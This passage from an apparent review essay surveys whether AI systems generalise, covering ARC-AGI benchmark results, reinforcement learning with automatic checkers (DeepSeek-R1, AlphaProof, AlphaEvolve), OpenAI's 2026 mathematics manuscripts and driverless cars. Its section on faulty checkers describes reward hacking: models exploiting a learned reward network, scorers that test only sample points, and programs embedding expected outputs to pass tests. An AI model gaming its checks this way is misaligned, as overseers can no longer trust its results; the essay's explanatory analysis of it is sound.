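so reversing one of the charges turns attraction into equally strong repulsion. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* describes tests in which researchers made such changes on purpose. They replaced amino acids in the pocket, or altered chemical groups on the molecule, until the two should no longer have fitted together. The programs sometimes shifted the molecule a little. Mostly they kept it near its original place, even where charges repelled each other or atoms had no room.

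Some of this failure probably arises because experimenters publish structures in which a molecule has bound, and hardly ever ones showing that a molecule did not bind. The programs must also give a position for every atom, so they had little opportunity to learn that a molecule may not belong in the pocket at all. The mistake still matters because drug designers often need to know whether a molecule binds.

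Altering a familiar case in this way can reveal that a program has learned which pockets go with which molecules without learning why. The program's high scores on natural proteins may still be deserved, but the altered cases matter to someone designing a new protein.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

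F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Kepler's laws predict planets' positions very well without describing any force. Newton's law of gravitation also covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned something like Newton's law.

The 2025 paper "What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a transformer about the size of GPT-2 that was trained on planetary motion, with up to 20 billion tokens of data, and predicted the planets' paths very accurately. The researchers then gave it a little information about a new quantity, the force on a planet, and examined how it filled in the rest, a method they call an inductive bias probe. If the network had organised what it knew around Newton's mechanics, its forces would fall to a quarter when the distance doubled and the masses stayed the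 same. The researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers, and the formula it found made no physical sense.

Training rewarded the network only for predicting the next position, so it had no particular reason to learn about force. That gap still matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on such probes also did better after further training on new tasks that depend on the same underlying rules.

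*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that nobody knew why the network had failed despite so much data, and looks for the answer in the assumptions built into a network's design. The probe might also underrate a network that contains the right information in a form that a few examples cannot bring out. A small network trained only on orbits is a poor guide to large language models, which are also trained on text that states Newton's law.

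### Puzzles with new rules

In all of these tests, researchers took a system with a known skill and looked for the limits of that skill. In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficient learning and introduced the ARC puzzles, which test that learning directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first pair might have three blue shapes and a red dot, and the largest shape turns red. The second might have four shapes and a green dot, and the largest turns green. Most people would see at once that with a yellow dot, the largest shape should turn yellow. Memorising the two examples doesn't help, and neither does memorising the rule, because the next puzzle has a different one.

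The puzzles rely only on basic ideas that Chollet expected every person to have, such as objects and counting. About 1,000 are public and intended for training. ARC Prize keeps others secret, including a private set of 120 used to test contest entries without internet access, according to the guide *Navigating ARC-AGI*.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, appeared in 2025. People with no training could solve all its tasks, but the best entry in that year's contest scored 24 per cent, at $0.20 a task. In December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen's entry for the Austrian project Fields Model had scored 91.25 per cent and that four teams had passed 85 per cent, the score required for the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, both give these figures.

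Passing the test did not always take a broadly capable system. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, solved 44 per cent of a public set of the original puzzles but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another small model, with 76 million weights, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Such models have learned only puzzles, so their scores are good evidence that a network can learn a new rule from few examples, but not that it can do anything else.

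ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, learn the controls, guess the goal and reach it efficiently. People can solve every game. In May, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored under 1 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent by July, a result that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

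| System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8 per cent | 97.5 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2 per cent | not reported |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that keeping the reasoning and compressing the history tripled GPT-5.6's score.

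The two headline scores for Astra come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the same "high" setting, the gap is wider, 54.8 per cent against 99.9. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the software, and also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. But the adapter gives the model back its own reasoning, which any human player would have, and supplies no hints about the games. The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score seems at least as relevant to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

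ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Astra wrote out the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening. Counting actions comes much nearer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a score alone does, because it measures experience in the game. But it leaves out Astra's experience before the test, which was vastly more than any person's.

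### Growing generality or targeted training

A rise from under 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent in four months could mean that the models became better at learning in general, or that developers trained them on tasks like those in the test. ARC Prize keeps the scored games hidden, so models could not have memorised them. But a company can make thousands of similar games and train its model on those, and outsiders cannot see how much of this training took place.

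Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at whatever they get to practise, and points to models that outscore law graduates on the bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses. He cites the company Mechanize, which describes one engineer spending a week building each practice environment to fix one failure seen in a leading model. If progress comes from this kind of targeted training, a benchmark score will rise quickly once the benchmark becomes a target, and skills that nobody targets will lag behind.

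In May, before the largest gains, Reed wrote that he had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises beyond what a model practises. Astra's score may be such evidence, because the games differ from one another and a model could win nearly all of them only if practice on some transferred to others. It is unclear how far the practice transferred, since a model might be good at quite a wide range of "small games without instructions" and still be far from generally competent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own warning that even a perfect score does not prove general AI, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

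ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a new version of the test with tasks that call for inventing new ideas, in early 2027. A high first score from models built before its release would be much more informative than a low one, because developers could not have aimed at the test. A low first score would be ambiguous, because people who design a harder benchmark naturally keep the tasks that current models fail, so the first scores start near zero partly by construction.

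Tasks that weren't chosen for being hard for AI avoid this problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This suggests that high scores still overstate the breadth of the models' competence. The test did not establish why they fell short, and a capable new employee might also miss the standard at first.

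## Mathematics and programming learned from automatic checkers, 2023 to 2026

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker serves the same purpose as the rules did in Go. The rules determined who had won each of AlphaZero's practice games, so more computing produced more scored games. With a proof checker or a test suite, more computing produces more scored proofs or programs.

The rules of Go also gave AlphaZero something to practise on, because every game starts from the same empty board and a copy of the program is always an opponent of the right strength. A proof checker only checks proofs, so someone has to supply statements that are hard enough to be worth attempting but not so hard that every attempt fails. The systems of 2023 to 2026 differ mainly in where their problems come from.

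### How one update works

A language model writes several complete attempts at the same question, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) · Σ_i (r_i − r̄) · ∇ log π(attempt i)

where G is the number of attempts, r̄ is their average reward and π(attempt i) is the probability that the model gave to that whole string of words. Subtracting the average means that an attempt counts for more if the others failed.

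Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Suppose also that four attempts, including both right ones, began by listing small cases. Their weights add up to 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1, and the weights of the other four add up to −1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to list small cases, although two of the attempts that did so failed.

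If the model chooses to list small cases with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z starts at 0, the initial probability is one half and the formula gives a gradient of 0.125. With a step size of 1, z rises to 0.125 and the probability to 53 per cent. Over thousands of questions, training repeatedly raises or lowers the probabilities of the same habits, and those that usually help gradually become more likely.

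If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-documented case in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first model, R1-Zero, that started from a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and went straight to practice on problems with checked answers. At this stage DeepSeek gave it no human solutions to imitate and instructed it only to write out reasoning followed by an answer.

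DeepSeek also divided each weight by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns the 0.75 and −0.25 in the example above into 1.73 and −0.58. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step. Over 10,400 steps it made about 5.3 million attempts, roughly the number of games AlphaGo Zero played. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

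DeepSeek put the cost of this stage at $202,000, or about 4 cents an attempt. Each attempt cost several hundred times as much as a game of Stratego did in training Ataraxos, but far less than paying a person to write out a solution. The $202,000 excludes pretraining and earlier experiments.

Pretraining mattered a great deal, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reinforce. If a model has a 15.6 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, 16 attempts will include at least one right answer 93 per cent of the time. If its chance is 0.1 per cent, that falls to less than 2 per cent. DeepSeek's researchers accept that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as many answers written by OpenAI's models that people had posted online. They describe reinforcement learning as picking out the good solutions from those the model could already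 produce.

The model's attempts grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, though nobody had rewarded the words themselves. Attempts in which the model rechecked its steps were presumably right more often, so training made rechecking more common.

People had written most of the questions: about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them.

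### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean, a proof checker, to mark its proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes proving a theorem as a game. The position is the list of what the prover knows and what it still has to show. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one step. For instance, to prove that there is always a prime number greater than n, the prover might tell Lean to take the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. If n = 4, this is 5, the smallest prime factor of 25. The factor must be greater than n, because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1.

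The prover loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the part that needs the most tactics counts. If one part takes three more tactics and the other five, the position is worth −5, not −8. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights and guides a tree search in the same way as AlphaZero's.

AlphaProof's network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate some 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The main training required many more problems than people had written in Lean, so the researchers had a language model translate about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The main training took about 80,000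 chip-days, which would cost nearly $4 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training specific to each problem. A language model writes many variants of the problem, and the prover practises on these until it can solve the original. A variant might ask for a proof only for even numbers, or only for numbers below some limit, according to a summary by Rute (2024) on a Lean forum of an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. On two sets of competition problems, the share solved was 15 percentage points higher with this extra training than with a 12-hour search on one chip. The training can take hundreds of chip-days per problem.

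At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, and a separate program solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the combined result as the first by an AI at silver-medal standard. But people had translated the problems into Lean, and the computation took days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

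AlphaProof is narrow in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its training covers number theory and algebra, but a very hard problem can require its own training run, as a new board game did for AlphaZero.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, published in May 2025, searches for better solutions to problems that have no single right answer but where a program can score any proposed solution. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function. The system keeps a population of programs, picks some of the best, and has language models propose changes to them. It runs and scores the new programs, then returns the good ones to the population, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. It also keeps some programs because they are unlike the others, which helps stop the search from settling too early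 on one idea.

During this search, only the programs improve. The language model's weights stay fixed, unlike in DeepSeek's method. The procedure resembles Pollack and Blair's experiment with backgammon, but the mutations come from a language model trained on a great deal of code instead of from random noise.

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the obvious way takes 8 multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. Applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians tried the system on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on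 several.

The method does not depend on Google's own models. The open-source program in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. The method needs people who can say precisely what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding unstated constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out only when they saw the results.

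### Models that set their own problems

In 2025 researchers also tried having language models supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that acts as both a proposer, which invents programming tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. The proposer writes a short program and an input. The computer runs the program and records the output, rejecting any program that crashes, is unsafe or gives different results on different runs.

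Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, so the input 47 gives the output 11. The system can set three kinds of task from this. It can show the program and the input and ask for the output. It can show the program and the output and ask for an input that fits. Here 29 is as good an answer as 47, and the computer can check it by running the program again. It can also show several inputs and outputs and ask for the program.

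The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.75. The reward is also 0 if the solver always succeeds, so the proposer does best with tasks the solver can only just manage. These tasks take the place of the equally strong opponent that self-play provides in Go.

The researchers trained two models of 7 billion weights this way. Their average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although all the practice was on code. Models of the same size trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written programming problems gained less than a point in mathematics.

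*SPIRAL* (2025) had two copies of a language model play simple zero-sum games in text, such as noughts and crosses and a version of poker with three cards, and rewarded the winner. Training on the poker game alone raised the mathematics test scores of a model with 4 billion weights by more than 8 per cent, although that training included no equations.

These gains are large, but the models were small and started from low scores. A pretrained model may fail questions it can almost answer because it stops too soon or presents its answer badly. Practice on almost any task that rewards careful work could correct that. The experiments are better evidence that practice with automatic checking brings out existing ability than that three-card poker teaches mathematics.

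### When the checker is wrong

The rules of Go always determine the winner correctly, but other checkers can be wrong. A model that only guesses at questions with four options will get two in eight right on average, the same numbers as in the worked example, so training would reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is much less likely to be right.

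Test suites have a similar weakness. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's programs are correct and the tests wrongly accept 2 per cent of the faulty ones. Of 1,000 programs, 50 correct ones and 19 faulty ones pass. More than a quarter of the rewarded programs are wrong, and training makes faulty programs like these more common too. The faulty share is larger on harder tasks. A program might even contain a list of the expected outputs, which is why developers keep the tests hidden.

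AlphaEvolve exploited gaps like these without any training. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes cases in which a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program checked only sample points. For example, x² − x is zero or positive at every whole number, so a checker that tries only whole numbers would accept it as never negative, although its value at 0.5 is −0.25.

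A proof checker is much harder to exploit because it verifies every step, but it does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from the premise that an odd number is divisible by 4, because that premise is never true. Misstated theorems did no harm in AlphaProof's training, but one would matter a great deal in a claim to have solved a famous problem.

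Neural networks are the easiest checkers to exploit. To train its model in writing and general conversation, DeepSeek trained a second network to predict which answers people would prefer and used its scores as rewards. The scores kept rising while the model's results in programming contests fell, because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring network. DeepSeek then limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

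Flawed tests can also make a capable model look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, was long the main test of AI programming. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4 per cent of them rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. The two errors shift scores in opposite directions, so it is hard to say what a score on this benchmark means.

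### From olympiad problems to research

*alphaproof and the imo*, a Lemmata blog post from before the 2025 olympiad, judged that anything people would call creative was still beyond AlphaProof, but that the proof checker might make the system easier to scale up. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, reaching the gold-medal standard. In late 2021 Christiano had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more.

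The 2025 models wrote ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit, and people marked their work. A proof in prose has no automatic checker, so some developers train one. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a trained verifier that the company used with its M3 model. By the company's own account, its scores were above the gold threshold on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 American olympiad. DeepSeek's model learned to exploit this kind of checker.

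FrontierMath, Epoch AI's problem set, tests harder mathematics. Its answers are mostly numbers or formulas that a program can check, and its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of 43 problems (97.6 per cent), and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

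The two percentages come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Correcting wrong answers would have raised the early score a little, but not enough to explain a rise of this size.

When a model is said to have solved an open problem, somebody has to establish that the result is new, which is unnecessary for tests with known answers. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that the person who runs a website on Erdős's problems had missed. The researchers withdrew the claim.

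### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, or about eleven for each published family. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

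According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, would lower that limit to 1/2.

Three levels of checking apply to these papers:

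- Lean has checked formal versions of about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If the formal statements are faithful, these results are very probably correct, though they may not be new or important.
- OpenAI's own staff reviewed papers before and after the release. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results had gone out without full verification, as Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others.
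- Independent mathematicians had confirmed none of the headline claims at the time of the release. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish, but the group had not endorsed the results.

Three withdrawals out of 722 would be a very low error rate if there were no other errors, but those three were found in one day. Reviewing hundreds of papers will take much longer, and some of them are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A checker rewards a proof for being correct, whether or not people can understand it.

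In September OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours, and formalising and checking the proof took another 17. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies this. If the allegations are true, the result is weaker evidence of what a model can find without people.

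### Was mathematics shallow?

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected training to succeed at mathematics sooner than at science, and it did. AlphaProof is also close to the shallow theorem-prover that Yudkowsky sketched, so the prediction holds up well for olympiad problems.

It is harder to apply to the later results. The models that went furthest in 2026 were general language models trained on much of what people have written, not provers trained on Lean alone, so their success does not show that a narrow system can do research mathematics. OpenAI has not disclosed the name of the model behind the October manuscripts, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its skill came from automatically checked practice.

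The manuscripts could eventually help settle the question. If most of the confirmed proofs are new combinations of known techniques, they fit Yudkowsky's idea of shallow work on a huge scale, and also what Demski called the deductive closure of human knowledge. If they contain concepts that mathematicians adopt and build on, "shallow" would be a poor description of the system or of the subject. A proof could be correct in either case, so mathematicians will need to understand the papers to tell which is true.

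### Do checked skills carry over to unchecked ones?

Much of what people want from AI, such as advice, writing and planning, has no automatic checker, so it matters whether a model trained on mathematics and programming also improves at these tasks. In his 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski expected some improvement, because step-by-step reasoning was already known to help with many kinds of task, and training with automatic checkers steers that reasoning towards steps that work.

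DeepSeek's experiments allow a fairly direct test. After R1-Zero, the company built its final model, R1, in stages, one of which was reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could compute. The table shows results before and after that stage.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, answers correct | 59.0 per cent | 74.0 per cent |
| Programming contests, rating | 1,534 | 1,687 |
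| SWE-bench Verified, problems solved | 39.6 per cent | 44.6 per cent |
| Following instructions about format (IF-Eval) | 71.7 per cent | 72.0 per cent |
| General requests, judged by GPT-4 (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 50.1 per cent | 55.8 per cent |
| General requests, judged by GPT-4 (ArenaHard) | 77.0 per cent | 73.2 per cent |

The model improved considerably on the kinds of task it had practised. It did slightly better on one test of general requests and slightly worse on another. The large gains on these two tests came later, when DeepSeek added human-style examples and rewards based on preferences, and the scores rose to 87.6 and 92.3 per cent. R1-Zero, which had trained only on automatically checked tasks, scored 24.7 per cent on the test where the later model scored 87.6.

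Poor scores on general requests may partly reflect style. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was hard to read, which would put off any judge even if the reasoning was good. But DeepSeek's results fit Forethought's view in September 2026 that what models learn from reinforcement learning still seemed to generalise only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, companies that want to automate AI research may have to build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

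In Absolute Zero, by contrast, practice on code raised scores in mathematics. But the two subjects are similar, because both require long chains of exact steps towards an answer that is either right or wrong. Together, the experiments suggest that the benefit extends to other tasks of that type and shrinks quickly on tasks that are less similar. There is less evidence from the largest models, because companies train them on checked and unchecked tasks together and rarely publish results for each stage.

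Programming shows a similar pattern. R1 had a contest rating of 2,029, above 96 per cent of human participants, while DeepSeek's earlier chat model had 1,134. The gain on SWE-bench was smaller, from 42.0 per cent of problems solved to 49.2 per cent. Contest problems are short and fully specified, while a real bug may involve many files and an unclear report. The faulty tests in SWE-bench account for some of the difference, and so does a shortage of practice. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on real software because running the tests for each attempt took too long.

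## Skills where practice is slow or costly, 2015 to 2026

A car journey or a chemistry experiment takes much longer than running a program's tests, and usually costs more. If a skill takes a billion trials to learn, the trials cost $1 million at a tenth of a cent each, but $10 billion at $10 each.

Delay is a separate obstacle that money only partly removes. If each trial takes a day and a laboratory can run a thousand at once, a billion trials take a million days, or about 2,700 years. Buying more equipment shortens this unless the choice of each trial depends on the previous result.

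It can also take many trials to tell which of two methods is better. Suppose one succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 52 per cent. After n trials of each, the measured difference has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). For the true difference of 0.02 to be twice the standard error, n must be 5,000, which means 10,000 trials in total. A Go program can play that many games at almost no cost. At $10 a trial, the comparison costs $100,000, and it works only if somebody can tell a success from a failure.

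### Why driving took so long

Driving looked like an early candidate for automation because people do so much of it. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence. That December Elon Musk expected full autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford promised to have large numbers of cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021. When 2021 came, Jain and colleagues gave a paper the title *Autonomy 2.0: Why is self-driving always 5 years away?*

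Most driving is routine, so a fleet of cars soon records more of it than a network can use. Rare situations are harder to learn, because a fleet that drives ten million kilometres will record a one-in-a-million-kilometre event only about ten times. People handle such events with knowledge from outside driving, such as what children tend to do when a ball rolls into the road.

Rare events also make it slow to prove that a car is safe. If fatal crashes happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below r, a fleet without any fatal crash needs

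n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this calculation in 2016. Using the American rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had covered almost exactly that distance with driverless cars by June 2026.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and the company now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which repeats a TechCrunch report. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, had counted 14 in September. The service is still an expensive way to move people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides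 in California that month, but the cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

Waymo reports on its website that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates a rate of 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Over that distance, that works out to about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82 per cent fewer. Waymo also reports a 95 per cent reduction for serious injuries. The company designed the comparison, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file.

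Police receive no report of an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raised the human figure to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74 per cent. The human figures exclude motorways.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study of 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers have. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a rate 4 per cent higher than people's in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's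 own number.

Even so, Waymo has struggled to fix how its cars behave in one rare situation. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, but in 2025 Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a pupil was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

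A learner driver needs to hear this rule only once, but Waymo's cars kept making the mistake after an attempted fix, as the Go program KataGo did with rings of stones. A car with such gaps can still be much safer than people on average, because the average depends mostly on common situations, in which the car never gets tired or drunk.

### A billion kilometres in ten days

Simulated practice avoids the cost and danger of learning on real roads. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built a driving simulator called Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Its simulated cars drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics chips, almost four times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had gone by mid-2026. The whole run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km.

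Gigaflow is cheap to run because it simulates little of the detail of real driving. The driving network receives numbers describing the road user it controls, others nearby, lane positions and traffic lights, rather than camera images. One network of six million weights controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 at a time. Training rewards it for reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalises it for running red lights or braking too sharply.

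Driving is not a zero-sum game, so self-play lacks the guarantee it has in chess. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes came in zero-sum games. In Diplomacy, agents that had practised only with copies of themselves could not cooperate with other players. Gigaflow reduces this problem by giving each simulated driver its own random reward weights, hidden from the others. Some drivers are cautious, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The network has to learn to handle all of them, whereas one trained only with polite copies of itself could learn to rely on their politeness.

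The simulated cars learned gradually. After 100 million steps of experience they still left their lanes and crashed. After a billion they drove forwards and avoided one another. Merging several blocked lanes into one became reliable only at 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km. As in the Generals.io experiments, the researchers trained mainly on the surprising moments and discarded up to 80 per cent of the rest, because there is soon nothing left to learn from ordinary driving.

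The network then beat specialist programs on three standard tests, two of them built from recordings of real traffic, although it had never trained on human driving. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes in one test, and the researchers judged that only five were its fault and avoidable. In a long simulated test it travelled more than 3 million km between incidents. This figure is not comparable with the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, because the other cars in the simulated test were copies of the same network, set to put safety first.

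Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests on real roads and did not address perception. Later research has tried to fill these gaps, with mixed results.

- Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen set out to repeat the method on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to drive a real car. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report an overall score of about 30 out of 100 on a test where Gigaflow's network had scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had 57 to 630 years of practice, compared with 9,500.
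- *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-following traffic. Self-play had twice as many updates and gave no consistent advantage, so some of Gigaflow's success may come from the sheer amount of practice.
- *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained networks that drive from images. A first network learned from exact positions, over 25 billion steps. A second network then drove from images while the first supplied the right action at each point. It reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than a network that learned from images by reward alone.

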